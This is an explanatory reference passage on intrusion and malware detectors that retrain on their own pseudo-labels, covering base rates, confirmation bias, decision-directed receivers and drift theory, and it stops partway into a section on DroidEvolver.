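# Intrusion detectors that train on their own labels: how errors become entrenched and what reduces the risk

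## What is a self-labelling intrusion detector, and why build one?

An intrusion detector is software that monitors a computer network or a single machine for signs of attack. Many detectors compare what they observe with signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet, so since the 1980s researchers have also built anomaly detectors, which keep a statistical profile of ordinary activity and flag departures from it. An anomaly is an event that is statistically unusual for the monitored system, whether or not it is an attack.

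A self-labelling intrusion detector records each event it flags as a threat and trains on those records. It can adapt to a changing network without anyone paying a person to check each event. The risk is that it also trains on its mistakes, treating them the same way as its correct findings. Researchers have studied this risk longest in malware detectors, which classify files, and their findings may not apply to network traffic.

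### The labelling cycle

For example, a detector on a company network might examine flows. A flow summarises one exchange between two machines. It records the addresses, ports, duration and number of bytes, but not the content. The cycle runs as follows.

1. The detector fits a model of normal behaviour to past flows that its operators assume to be mostly benign.
2. It gives each new flow a score for how badly the flow fits that model.
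3. It flags the flows whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It labels the flagged flows "threat" and, often by default, all the others "benign".
5. It retrains on the enlarged data.
6. The retrained model scores the next batch, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 turns a statistical finding into a claim about somebody's intentions. Suppose the company moves its nightly backups to a new server. A huge transfer at three in the morning to a previously unseen address fits the old profile badly, so the detector is right to flag it as an anomaly. But the label "threat" is wrong, because the ground truth (what the event really was, as established independently of the detector) is a backup.

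The effect of the wrong label depends on the design. Some detectors train a classifier to separate normal traffic from attacks, so the backup becomes a training example of an attack. Others keep only a profile of normal traffic and leave flagged flows out of it, so they never learn that the backup is normal. Missed attacks, by contrast, enter the profile as normal traffic. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson listed this among the problems of anomaly detection, noting that an attacker might get the system used to his own activity.

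### Who selects and who labels

This cycle combines three techniques that people often confuse. Anomaly detection on its own needs no labels. It ranks events by how unusual they are, without determining whether they are attacks.

Self-training starts from a small set of events with trustworthy labels. As Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova (2022), in *SoK*, describe it, a model trained on that set predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and then retrains on the mixture of both. The predicted labels are pseudo-labels: labels that a model assigns to unlabelled data and that then serve for training. To keep out the doubtful ones, most versions apply a confidence threshold. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, a study of malware detection, write the usual rule like this, where ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the probability that the model gives to class k and τ is the threshold:

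$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k \hat{y}^{(k)} & \text{if } \max_k \hat{y}^{(k)} \ge \tau \\ \text{unlabelled} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With τ at 0.95, a file that the model rates 97% likely to be malware enters the training set as malware, and a file rated 80% likely stays out. The confidence is the model's own estimate, so it can be high even when the model is wrong, and the threshold doesn't keep those mislabelled files out of the training set.

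In active learning, the model selects the cases it would learn most from, a human reviewer labels them, and the model retrains on those labels. In a common variant called uncertainty sampling, the model selects the cases it is least confident about, which are the same cases that self-training discards.

| Technique | Events the model selects | Who assigns the label |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | The most unusual | Nobody |
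| Self-training | Those it is most confident about | The model |
| Active learning | Those it is least sure of, in the common variant | A reviewer |
| Self-labelling detector | The most unusual | The model |

The self-labelling detector in the last row combines anomaly detection, which it uses to select events, with self-training, which it uses to label them. This combination is more fragile than either method alone because the selected events are outliers. They lie far from the data on which the model was fitted, so the model has little basis for deciding whether they are hostile. A high anomaly score measures an event's distance from familiar data and is easily mistaken for the probability of an attack.

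### Why labels are scarce

Having people label the data instead is harder in security than in most fields that use machine learning, as Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova explain. Almost anyone can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, and the answer will be the same in ten years, but labelling a security event may require an expert and further checks, and the label may not stay correct. They cite an estimate by Miller and others that an entire company has the resources to label only 80 malware samples a day.

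They split the budget for a detector that uses unlabelled data into three parts:

$$\mathcal{B} = \mathcal{U} + \mathcal{L} + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} \mathcal{C}_x$$

Here U is the cost of collecting and storing unlabelled data, L is the cost of labelling, and ε is everything else, such as tuning and computing time. L is a sum over individual cases x, each with its own labelling cost C. Unlabelled traffic is cheap because a network produces it continuously. Labelling has no such economy of scale. A self-labelling detector is meant to bring L close to zero.

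Of the three kinds of data they compare, network traffic is the hardest to label. A phishing page is malicious no matter who visits it, and public lists of such pages exist. Files are easy to obtain in bulk, although the automatic services that scan them can disagree. To certify a network flow as benign, someone must establish that neither of the two machines is compromised. Certifying a flow as an attack is just as hard, because an infected computer still sends ordinary traffic, so one cannot simply mark everything that comes from it. A company also cannot reuse another company's labels, because behaviour that is anomalous on one network may be normal on another. For example, a nightly transfer of several terabytes would be alarming at a law firm but routine at a film studio.

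It is sometimes unclear what a label refers to. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) gives the example of a flow labelled "port scan" in ICMP, the protocol that machines use for status and error messages. The label could mean either that malware sent the message while looking for victims or that a benign machine sent it in reply to a probe of a closed port. The paper also estimates that labelling a dataset takes at least as long as generating it.

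There are few figures from real reviewers, and those at hand concern unusual e-mails, not network flows. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), analysts needed on average 10.6 minutes to label 20 cases, or about half a minute each, but they rated their pre-experiment ability to label such cases correctly at only 5.7 out of 10. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) reports that about ten rounds of labelling took several weeks inside a large organisation, even when a round held only a handful of cases. Agreement between reviewers was relatively low. Privacy rules had hidden part of the information from them, which made the task harder than it might be elsewhere. Access to knowledgeable reviewers seems to have limited labelling more than the time spent on each case.

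It is uncertain how far this generalises. Braun, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2023) wrote in *Understanding the Process of Data Labeling in Cybersecurity* that many works assume that labelling is costly, but that they had found none that examined the process from practitioners' perspective.

### Why one good set of labels does not last

A company cannot pay for labels just once, because networks change. Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between the data and the correct labels. Alam and colleagues distinguish three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a firm adopts a new video-conferencing tool and its traffic looks different from one week to the next. In label shift, the proportion of each label changes, for instance because attacks become more frequent. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, as would happen if attackers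 started using a remote-administration tool that only the IT department used before. It is hard to tell from a finite sample which of these has occurred, and security researchers generally use "concept drift" for all of them.

A detector in a drifting environment has to retrain, but correct labels take time to get. In malware detection, files queue for analysis in a sandbox, an isolated machine where software can run harmlessly, and human analysts are even scarcer than sandboxes. During the wait, the old model keeps missing whatever is new. Pseudo-labels are available immediately, so the detector can retrain without this delay.

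Alam and colleagues use a toy example to show why self-labelling can work. They take two groups of points on a plane, separated by a straight line, and slowly rotate the points. A classifier that keeps its original line ends up misclassifying most of them. A classifier that labels the points after each small turn, and refits its line to those labels, follows the rotation to the end. The turns must be small enough that the old line still classifies most points correctly at each step. They warn that on real malware data, naive use of the same method can make detection worse through self-poisoning, the decline of a model caused by training on its own wrong labels.

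Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the benefit of unlabelled data should be measured against a model that has the same labelling budget but ignores the unlabelled data. They reviewed 48 studies of threat detection and found none that met all their requirements for showing a benefit. In their own benchmark of nine methods on nine public datasets, using unlabelled data gave a small but statistically significant gain in some cases. As of 2022, the case for self-labelling rested more on reducing cost and delay than on any demonstrated gain in accuracy.

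### An anomaly is not yet an attack

The best-known objection to this approach comes from Sommer and Paxson (2010). Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, asked why anomaly detection, though popular in research, was so little used on real networks when machine learning was succeeding elsewhere. Part of their answer is that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has seen before. Spam filters work because they train on plenty of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of benign behaviour, and must treat anything unlike them as suspect. That would be sound in a closed world, where the training data contained every kind of benign behaviour, but network traffic varies enormously, especially over short periods, and harmless novelties turn up all the time.

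They also point out that a detector reports that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. They call this difference the semantic gap. Closing it takes knowledge that the traffic does not contain, such as what the organisation permits and which machines are under test this week. With an ordinary anomaly detector, an analyst supplies that knowledge afterwards, but a self-labelling detector records the label "threat" without consulting an analyst.

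Records from a working security centre give an idea of how wide the gap can be. In 2024 Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. For the last twenty months of the data, they sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
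|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt at an attack | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |

A benign trigger is an alert that fired correctly on activity the organisation had a good reason for. External testers the centre had engaged caused 2.7 million of them. The most persistent "attacker" in the record, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's blocking system.

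These alerts came from hand-written rules at a single research institution, so they are not direct evidence of an anomaly detector's error rate. They do show that activity flagged as suspicious may not be hostile, even when experts write the rules. The share of alerts that are threats also depends heavily on the definition of "threat". It is at least a quarter if failed attempts count, and about one in ten thousand if only successful attacks do.

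An attack also need not be an anomaly. Yang and colleagues examined a period with eleven successful attacks, four of which set off no network alert. Many of the eleven began with a legitimate user's account, and a login from abroad is not unusual at a centre whose researchers log in from all over the world.

### How many of the labels are wrong at the start?

Even a detector with a very low error rate can produce mostly wrong labels, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. The detector catches 80 of the 100 and flags 0.1% of the benign flows. Rounded, the day looks like this:

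| | Attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The usual error measures all come from this table. The false positive rate is the share of benign events that the detector flags as threats, here 0.1%. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag, here 20%. Its complement, the share of attacks detected, is recall, and stands at 80%. Precision is the share of flagged events that really are attacks: 80 out of 1,080, or 7.4%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

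$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which on a scale from 0 to 100 gives about 13.6. The harmonic mean stays low if either component is low, so a good recall cannot hide a bad precision. Plain accuracy hides it very well. This detector classifies 99.9% of all flows correctly, and a detector that never flagged anything would do better still, with 99.99%.

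About 93 of every 100 "threat" labels in the example are therefore wrong before any retraining has taken place. The reason is the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. With π for the base rate, d for recall and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

and with π at 0.0001 the term for benign traffic swamps the other one. Better recall hardly helps: catching all 100 attacks raises precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01%, a tenfold improvement, raises it to about 44%, which still leaves more than half of the threat labels wrong.

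This argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999; journal version 2000). He imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the example above, about 2% would be. He concluded that the false alarm rate, not the ability to detect attacks, limits an intrusion detector.

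He said that his inputs were assumptions and raised an objection to them himself. An intruder who works for weeks under a stolen identity leaves far more than ten records, which raises the base rate and therefore the precision. He thought the scenario still fitted more immediate attacks, often over a network, where nobody has watched the intruder for long beforehand. The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. On a network exposed to constant scanning, counting every failed probe would raise it greatly. The 7.4% figure follows from his assumptions, but the precision of any detector depends on the base rate.

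Newer models can also have low precision. *HIDBench* (2026) tested large language models as detectors of intrusions on individual machines. Average precision was 0.839 on one part of a collection of attack recordings, but 0.237 on the corresponding part of a harder collection. For another pair of corresponding parts, it fell from 0.781 to 0.071. Overlapping attacks and other difficulties in the data can lower precision, as can a low base rate, so the drop doesn't test Axelsson's formula. It does mean that high precision on one dataset is a poor guide to the quality of the labels on the next.

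Axelsson expected a human operator to stop believing such alarms. That is bad for security, but it keeps the false alarms from being treated as facts. A self-labelling detector without a reviewer trains on all 1,080 "attack" labels, of which 1,000 are false. Only 20 of its 998,920 "benign" labels are wrong, but those 20 are a fifth of the day's attacks.

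## How does one wrong label lead to more?

A false alarm that enters the training data affects which events the next version of the detector flags. The backup job described earlier is a useful example to follow through several rounds.

### A backup job becomes an example of an attack

Suppose the detector trains a classifier to separate attacks from benign traffic and retrains it once a day. This example uses invented figures but follows the steps of the labelling cycle.

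1. On Monday night the backup sends 400 gigabytes to an address that no machine on the network has contacted before. The anomaly score exceeds the threshold, and the detector flags the flow.
2. The detector stores the flow with the label "threat".
3. On Tuesday the classifier retrains. It has few examples of attacks, so one more carries a lot of weight. Large transfers at night to new addresses now count as evidence of an attack.
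4. On Tuesday night the backup runs again. The training data contain an almost identical flow with the label "threat", and the classifier rates the new flow 97% likely to be an attack.
5. The second flow joins the first. By the end of the week the training set holds five "attacks" that closely resemble one another.

The error spreads beyond repeats of the original event when a different benign event resembles the mislabeled examples closely enough. The following week, the design department starts sending large video files to a client in the evenings. The original classifier would have let these transfers pass, but they now resemble five events recorded as attacks, so the detector flags them too. After training on these new labels, it also treats transfers that are smaller or earlier in the day as suspicious.

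If a detector keeps only a profile of normal traffic, the backup looks just as unusual on the hundredth night as on the first.

### A missed attack becomes part of normal traffic

The opposite error starts with an attack that doesn't look unusual enough to be flagged. Suppose an intruder copies a few hundred megabytes a day from a file server to a rented machine abroad. The detector flags flows that score above 10, and this one scores 8, so it enters the training data as benign. After retraining, the detector treats small daily transfers to that address as a little more normal, and the next one scores 7. If the intruder later copies more at a time, the larger transfer might score 9 and pass as well, whereas the original detector would have scored it 12 and flagged it.

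A single missed attack usually has less influence than a single false alarm. In the base-rate example of the previous section, false alarms make up most of the "threat" class, but 20 missed attack flows will hardly change a model that averages over nearly a million benign flows. The effect is larger if the attack repeats every day, or if the model judges each event by its nearest neighbours in the training data, since a few mislabelled neighbours are then enough to change the result. The missed attack is also harder to find afterwards, because the copying produces no alert, while the backup produces one every night and somebody may eventually ask why.

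Designers can reduce one kind of wrong label by accepting more of the other. Alam and colleagues let their malware detector label a file as benign only at very high confidence, with base thresholds between 0.96 and 0.98 depending on the type of model, but accepted a "malware" label at 0.63 to 0.70. They reasoned that developers of benign apps have no motive to disguise them, whereas malware often imitates benign software. On a collection of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, the detector labeled far more benign apps as malware than malware as benign, and the share grew over time, especially after the fourth year. The effect of these wrong labels varied by type of model. The false positive rate rose as a result in one of the three types but fell in another, and the researchers attribute the fall to the tolerance of neural networks for noisy labels.

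### Why a confidence threshold does not keep the errors out

The confidence threshold used in self-training works only as well as the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the files that a calibrated model rates 95% likely to be malware, about 95 in 100 are malware, so a threshold of 0.95 lets through at most about five wrong labels in 100. If the model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95% or more, the same threshold lets through one wrong label in five, and this error rate can't be detected from the confidence scores alone.

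Alam and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on the same Android apps. The basic model was markedly overconfident. They could bring confidence and accuracy closer together by changing the training data, chiefly with mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two examples:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

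Each training example blends the features and labels of two files in a random proportion. A blend of 70% malware and 30% benign file gets the label 0.7, so training is less likely to push every prediction towards 0 or 1. However, a model that is well calibrated on past data may not be well calibrated on new kinds of event, which are the ones an anomaly detector picks out.

Retraining can also make calibration worse, because the model fits its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave a neural network the true labels of a few images and let it label the rest, updating those labels after each pass through the data. With plain pseudo-labelling,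 the network became much more certain about the images it got wrong as training went on.

They tested two remedies, mixup and a rule that every batch of 100 training images contain at least 16 with true labels. The table gives the share of validation images that the network misclassified.

| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
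| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The same type of network, trained on the true labels alone, had a test error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because the set-up was slightly different, but plain pseudo-labelling seems to have raised the error with 500 true labels and lowered it with 4,000. The two remedies weren't enough for every network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a second type still misclassified 29.5% of the images until the researchers added further regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

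Arazo and colleagues explain the importance of the true labels by splitting the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, into two parts:

$$\ell = N_l\,\bar{\ell}_l + N_u\,\bar{\ell}_u$$

N_l is the number of examples with true labels, N_u is the number with pseudo-labels, and the barred terms are the average losses on each group. When N_u is much larger than N_l, fitting the model's own labels reduces the loss far more than fitting the true ones. In a self-labelling detector, N_u grows relative to N_l every day. If the detector starts with 500 verified attacks and adds 1,080 "threat" labels a day, as in the base-rate example, the verified attacks make up about 1.5% of its "threat" class after 30 days.

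The quality of the first labels also matters. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias was more severe when there were fewer true labels, and that better pseudo-labels early in training led to a better final model. By this reasoning, a detector starts at a disadvantage if 93% of its first threat labels are wrong. But these experiments used data that didn't change over time, and Arazo and colleagues deliberately kept the classes equal in size. Network traffic does change, and attacks are rare, so the error rates from these experiments don't apply to intrusion detectors, although the same mechanism may.

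A stricter threshold can make a model miss more malware, because the cases that pass it are mostly ones the model already handles well. When Alam and colleagues replaced their adaptive thresholds with the single high one they used for benign files, false positives fell a little. But the share of malware missed over the first six test months rose from 26.6% to 31.2% for one type of model and from 21.4% to 25.1% for another, while hardly changing for XGBoost. A threshold strict enough to exclude nearly every wrong label may also exclude the new malware that the retraining was supposed to capture.

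### Why new kinds of event get old labels

A classifier's probabilities must add up to 100% across the labels it has, and those labels usually don't include "none of these". When the backup first appears, a two-class detector can only label it as an attack or as ordinary traffic of a known kind, even though it hasn't been trained on any examples of backups to that server.

It would be natural to expect low confidence in such cases. Some models behave in the opposite way. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes a score s and turns it into a probability:

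$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose the training data contained transfers of up to 20 gigabytes, and the fitted score is s = (size in gigabytes − 10)/5. A transfer of 10 gigabytes gets a probability of 50%, and one of 20 gigabytes gets 88%. The 400-gigabyte backup gets a score of 78 and a probability indistinguishable from 100%, because the score keeps rising with size even though the backup is 20 times larger than anything in the training data. Decision trees don't extrapolate like this, but they too have to assign an unfamiliar case to one of the groups they formed from familiar ones.

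Alam and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Windows files into ten malware families and a benign class, then tested it on malware from families that were not in its training data. Depending on how many new families they included, the classifier labelled only 6.6% to 9.8% of these files as benign and assigned the rest to one of the ten old families. That is a good result for detecting malware, but every family label was wrong. The model's confidence was a weak guide to which files were new, scoring about 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

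What such labels do to further training is the subject of Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*. They trained image classifiers with 40 true labels and 50,000 unlabelled photographs from CIFAR-10, and then mixed in images that belonged to none of the ten classes, up to half of the unlabelled pool. Their main warning sign is the class concentration index, which measures how unevenly the predictions are spread over the K classes:

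$$\text{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}_c \log\frac{\bar{p}_c}{1/K}$$

Here p̄_c is the model's average probability for class c over the unlabelled images. The index is 0 if this average is the same for all classes. With ten classes, it would reach about 2.3 if the model assigned every image to the same class.

When half of the pool was photographs of house numbers, the index rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for FixMatch, a common self-training method with a fixed confidence threshold. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%, well within the variation between runs, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. Images closer to the original classes reduced accuracy more. Photographs from a related collection with 100 other classes lowered FixMatch's accuracy to 62.5%, and lowered that of FlexMatch, which adapts its threshold to each class, from 79.2% to 64.3%.

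Chen and colleagues interpret the rising index as hidden deterioration of the model, but part of the rise may have a simpler cause. They compute the index over the whole unlabelled pool, including the house numbers, and pictures that look alike will tend to land in the same few classes even if the model has learned nothing wrong from them. The confidence threshold also worked well, since unfamiliar images passed it at roughly 1% to 5% of the rate of familiar ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar events are concentrated in a few old classes, but weaker evidence that training on them harms the model. The figures for the related images are more worrying for a network detector, because a new backup job has much in common with data theft, more than a house number has with a horse.

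### How fast can the errors grow?

Whether these errors die out or accumulate depends on how many new ones each wrong label causes. A simple model, devised for this reference as an illustration and not taken from any study, makes this easier to see. Let e(t) be the false positive rate in round t, with e(0) the rate before any retraining. The spread factor g is the number of new false flags that one uncorrected wrong label causes in the next round. The correction share c is the share of wrong labels that someone corrects before retraining. Then

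$$e(t+1) = e(0) + g(1-c)\,e(t)$$

The first term is the error rate that the detector would have anyway, and the second comes from its own wrong labels. In the base-rate example, the detector raises 1,000 false alarms on the first day. If g is 0.9 and nobody corrects anything, they cause 900 more on the second day, which makes 1,900. Those cause 1,710 more on the third day, for a total of 2,710. The additions get smaller each time, and as long as g(1−c) is below 1 the rate settles at

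$$e^{*} = \frac{e(0)}{1-g(1-c)}$$

The model gives these results when e(0) is 0.1%. The last column applies the long-run rate to the base-rate example, where precision started at 7.4%, on the assumption that the detector still catches 80 attacks a day.

| g | c | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run | Long-run precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.19% | 0.47% | 0.69% | 1% | 0.8% |
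| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 4.2% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.22% | 0.99% | 3.2% | keeps growing | – |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 3.1% |

In the first row, each wrong label causes less than one new wrong label, yet the false positive rate still rises to ten times its starting value. Correcting half of the wrong labels keeps it below twice the starting value. With g at 1.2 and no correction, each round adds more wrong labels than the one before. To prevent this, g(1−c) must be below 1, so c must exceed 1 − 1/g, or about 17%. If c is only slightly above that, the rate still climbs high before it levels off, reaching 2.5% at c = 0.2.

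We can calculate g for one simple design. Suppose a detector keeps only a profile of normal traffic, retrains each round on the latest flows it did not flag, and sets its threshold so that the most unusual 0.1% of those training flows lie above it. In the first round, it flags the most unusual 0.1% of benign traffic. Those flows are missing from the next training set, so the new threshold also excludes the most unusual 0.1% of the flows that remain. New traffic still contains flows of both kinds, and the detector now flags about 0.2%. Each further round adds about 0.1 percentage points, so the rate reaches about 1.1% ten rounds after the first. This corresponds to g = 1, even though all the traffic is benign. The calculation assumes that retraining doesn't change how the detector ranks flows from least to most unusual.

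The model is linear, so it counts every wrong label as equally harmful, although in a real detector the fiftieth copy of the same backup presumably adds less than the first. It works only for small rates, because a growing rate would eventually pass 100%. It also leaves out missed attacks and assumes that each label affects only one round of training, while real training sets often keep old labels for months. Most importantly, the values 0.9 and 1.2 are not measurements. The true value of g would depend on how much benign traffic resembles the mislabelled events and how much weight the new labels carry in training, and it could differ from week to week on the same network.

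### Receivers that settled on one answer

Engineers met the same problem more than fifty years ago in radio and radar. A receiver has to decide repeatedly whether a noisy measurement contains a signal. Good decisions depend on how common signals are, because a doubtful measurement is more likely to contain a signal if signals are common. If nobody knows how common they are, the receiver can estimate this from its own past decisions. *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors* (Kazakos, 1974) describes the principle that such a "decision-directed" receiver treats all its past decisions as correct.

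The procedure is short. After n measurements, of which the receiver has classified n₁ as signals, its estimate of the frequency is p = n₁/n. If f₁(x) is the probability density of measurement x when a signal is present, and f₂(x) the density when there is only noise, the receiver reports a signal if

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_2(x)} \ge \frac{1-p}{p}$$

When p, the detector's prior probability of a signal, is 0.5, a measurement has to be as likely under "signal" as under "noise" to be labeled a signal. When p is 0.1, it has to be nine times as likely, and when p is 0.01, 99 times. A run of missed signals lowers p, which raises the required ratio and leads to more missed signals.

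Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, showed that this process can run away, so that the estimate converges to 0 or 1 and the receiver gives the same answer whatever it measures. This can happen at any signal strength. It is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio, but quite improbable once the signal is even moderately strong.

A receiver that avoids a runaway may still settle on the wrong value. As Kazakos shows, if the estimate settles at some value q, then q must equal the share of measurements that the receiver classifies as signals when it uses q. With π for the true frequency, and R(q) for the set of measurements that it then classifies as signals, this means

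$$q = \pi\int_{R(q)} f_1(x)\,dx + (1-\pi)\int_{R(q)} f_2(x)\,dx$$

and in general the solution is not π. A worked case, which is not from Kazakos, gives an idea of the size of the error. Let 30% of the measurements contain a signal, and let signal and noise follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, an estimate that starts at 30% settles near 24%. If they are only one standard deviation apart, a receiver that starts from the correct 30% reports signals about 17% of the time. Once its estimate has sunk to 17%, it reports them about 5% of the time, and the estimate heads towards zero.

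In these analyses, the receiver's engineer knows the curves for signal and noise exactly, and only the frequency is uncertain. Kazakos used the known curves to make a correction that brings the estimate to the true frequency as it converges. Nobody has such curves for attacks and benign traffic, so an intrusion detector lacks this advantage. The role of separation between the classes does carry over. Learning from one's own decisions is mostly harmless where the classes are easy to tell apart but ruinous where they overlap, and attacks that use legitimate accounts overlap a great deal with normal activity.

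### When can self-training follow a moving boundary?

The receivers dealt with conditions that stayed the same, whereas a self-labelling detector has to keep up with a changing network. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, worked out how large the error can become when a classifier has true labels only at the beginning and then relabels and retrains at every step. Their main theorem concerns linear classifiers with two classes and assumes that:

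- at every step, some classifier separates almost all the data with a margin of 1/R, a strip around the boundary that is nearly empty;
- between one step and the next, the examples of each class move by a distance of at most ρ, which is smaller than the margin;
- the proportion of the two classes stays the same;
- the data are not too large on average, with B as the limit.

They measure error by the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for one that is correct by a full margin, and in between for close calls. It can therefore never be lower than the error rate. If the first classifier has a loss of α₀ and each step provides n unlabelled examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss after T steps is at most

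$$\beta^{\,T+1}(\alpha_0 + s), \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

The term s allows for the limited number of examples and shrinks towards zero as n grows:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)} + 4BR\right)$$

Any guarantee depends on the margin. In the earlier example of the rotating points, each turn must be small enough that no example moves further than the width of the empty strip. Refitting then restores the margin before the next turn. If the classes are perfectly separable and data are unlimited, the error stays at zero.

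Any initial error can grow, however. Since β is at least 2, the bound at least doubles with each step. Even with unlimited data and almost no movement, an initial loss of 0.1% gives a bound above 100% after nine steps, which guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be far below the bound, but Kumar and colleagues also constructed cases in which it does grow exponentially. Starting from 0.1%, it can reach 50% after 20 steps, however much unlabelled data there is. If the data don't move at all, the loss grows at most linearly, from 0.1% to no more than 1.1% after ten steps, but leaving the classifier alone would have kept it at 0.1%.

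The choice of loss function also affects how errors spread. The ramp loss limits the influence of any single example. With the more common hinge loss, one distant example can outweigh many near ones, and the researchers found a case in which two rounds of self-training leave every example misclassified. This matters for anomaly detectors because they collect distant examples. However, the researchers note that the hinge loss tends to do better in practice because it is easier to optimise.

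Under more favourable assumptions, a version of self-training ends with the best possible classifier at the last step. The assumptions are that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, that the clouds move slowly compared with the distance between them, and that the first classifier is close to the best one. The result also requires unlimited unlabelled data and assumes, without proof, that the retraining finds the best solution near the old one.

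Kumar and colleagues rotated images of handwritten digits step by step from upright to an angle of 55 to 60 degrees. A classifier trained on the upright digits recognised 31.9% of the fully rotated ones. Self-training directly on the fully rotated digits raised this only to 33.0%, but self-training at each small step raised it to 87.9%. On real school portraits taken over several decades, the gain was smaller, from 75.3% to 83.8%.

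Regularisation was essential. Without it, a model that has just labelled the data already fits those labels perfectly, so training on them does not push it to change. In a comparison on the turned digits, removing regularisation reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and more data did little to close the gap. Using probabilities instead of definite labels had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 44.1%. Arazo and colleagues had found such "soft" labels better than definite ones, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because that earlier work used data that did not shift and added a term to the loss that pushes each prediction towards a single class.

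Alam and colleagues extended the theorem to malware by giving each class its own rate of movement. Malware changes faster than benign software, so its part of the error bound is larger. They take this to explain why detectors miss malware more often than they flag benign files. A larger bound is consistent with a higher error but doesn't prove it. They also keep the theorem's assumption that class proportions stay constant, which would not hold during a wave of new attacks.

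The result most relevant to the backup job comes from Kumar and colleagues' repeat of the digit test, in which no image turned gradually. At each step they replaced more of the upright digits with fully turned ones, so the mixture changed slowly but each new image was already far from the old ones. Step-by-step self-training failed here, reaching 33.5% accuracy, practically the same as going straight to the final data. A slow increase in video traffic, or a gradual move from one software version to the next, may resemble the gradually turning digits. The backup job changes the mixture instead, because on Monday night it adds one flow that is far from everything in the training data, and no intermediate flows connect it to traffic that the detector already labels correctly.

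## What happened when malware detectors retrained on their own labels?

To find out whether wrong labels die out or accumulate on real data, researchers need dated files spanning several years, and true labels that they can withhold from the detector and later use to check its predictions. Malware comes closest to meeting these needs. A research group at King's College London notes on its website that network intrusions can be sporadic and short-lived, whereas malware is common enough for researchers to collect examples over time. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026) consider Android a special case within computer security because AndroZoo and similar collections hold many dated apps, both benign and malicious, and keep adding new ones.

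Most of the experiments follow the same steps. The researchers train a detector on the first months of a collection, using true labels. The detector then classifies the next month's files, assigns pseudo-labels to some of them, retrains, and moves on to the following month. The researchers compare its verdicts with the true labels for these later files, which it never receives. In AndroZoo, the true labels are based on the verdicts of several antivirus products, so they may also contain errors.

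### DroidEvolver and the vote of five models

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, presented an Android malware detector that updates itself without human help. It contains five linear models, each of which adds up weighted features of an app, such as the system functions it calls, and compares the total with a cut-off. A set of seminar notes, *DroidEvolver Self Evolving Android Malware Detection System (Seminar 4.2)* (2024), outlines how the update works:

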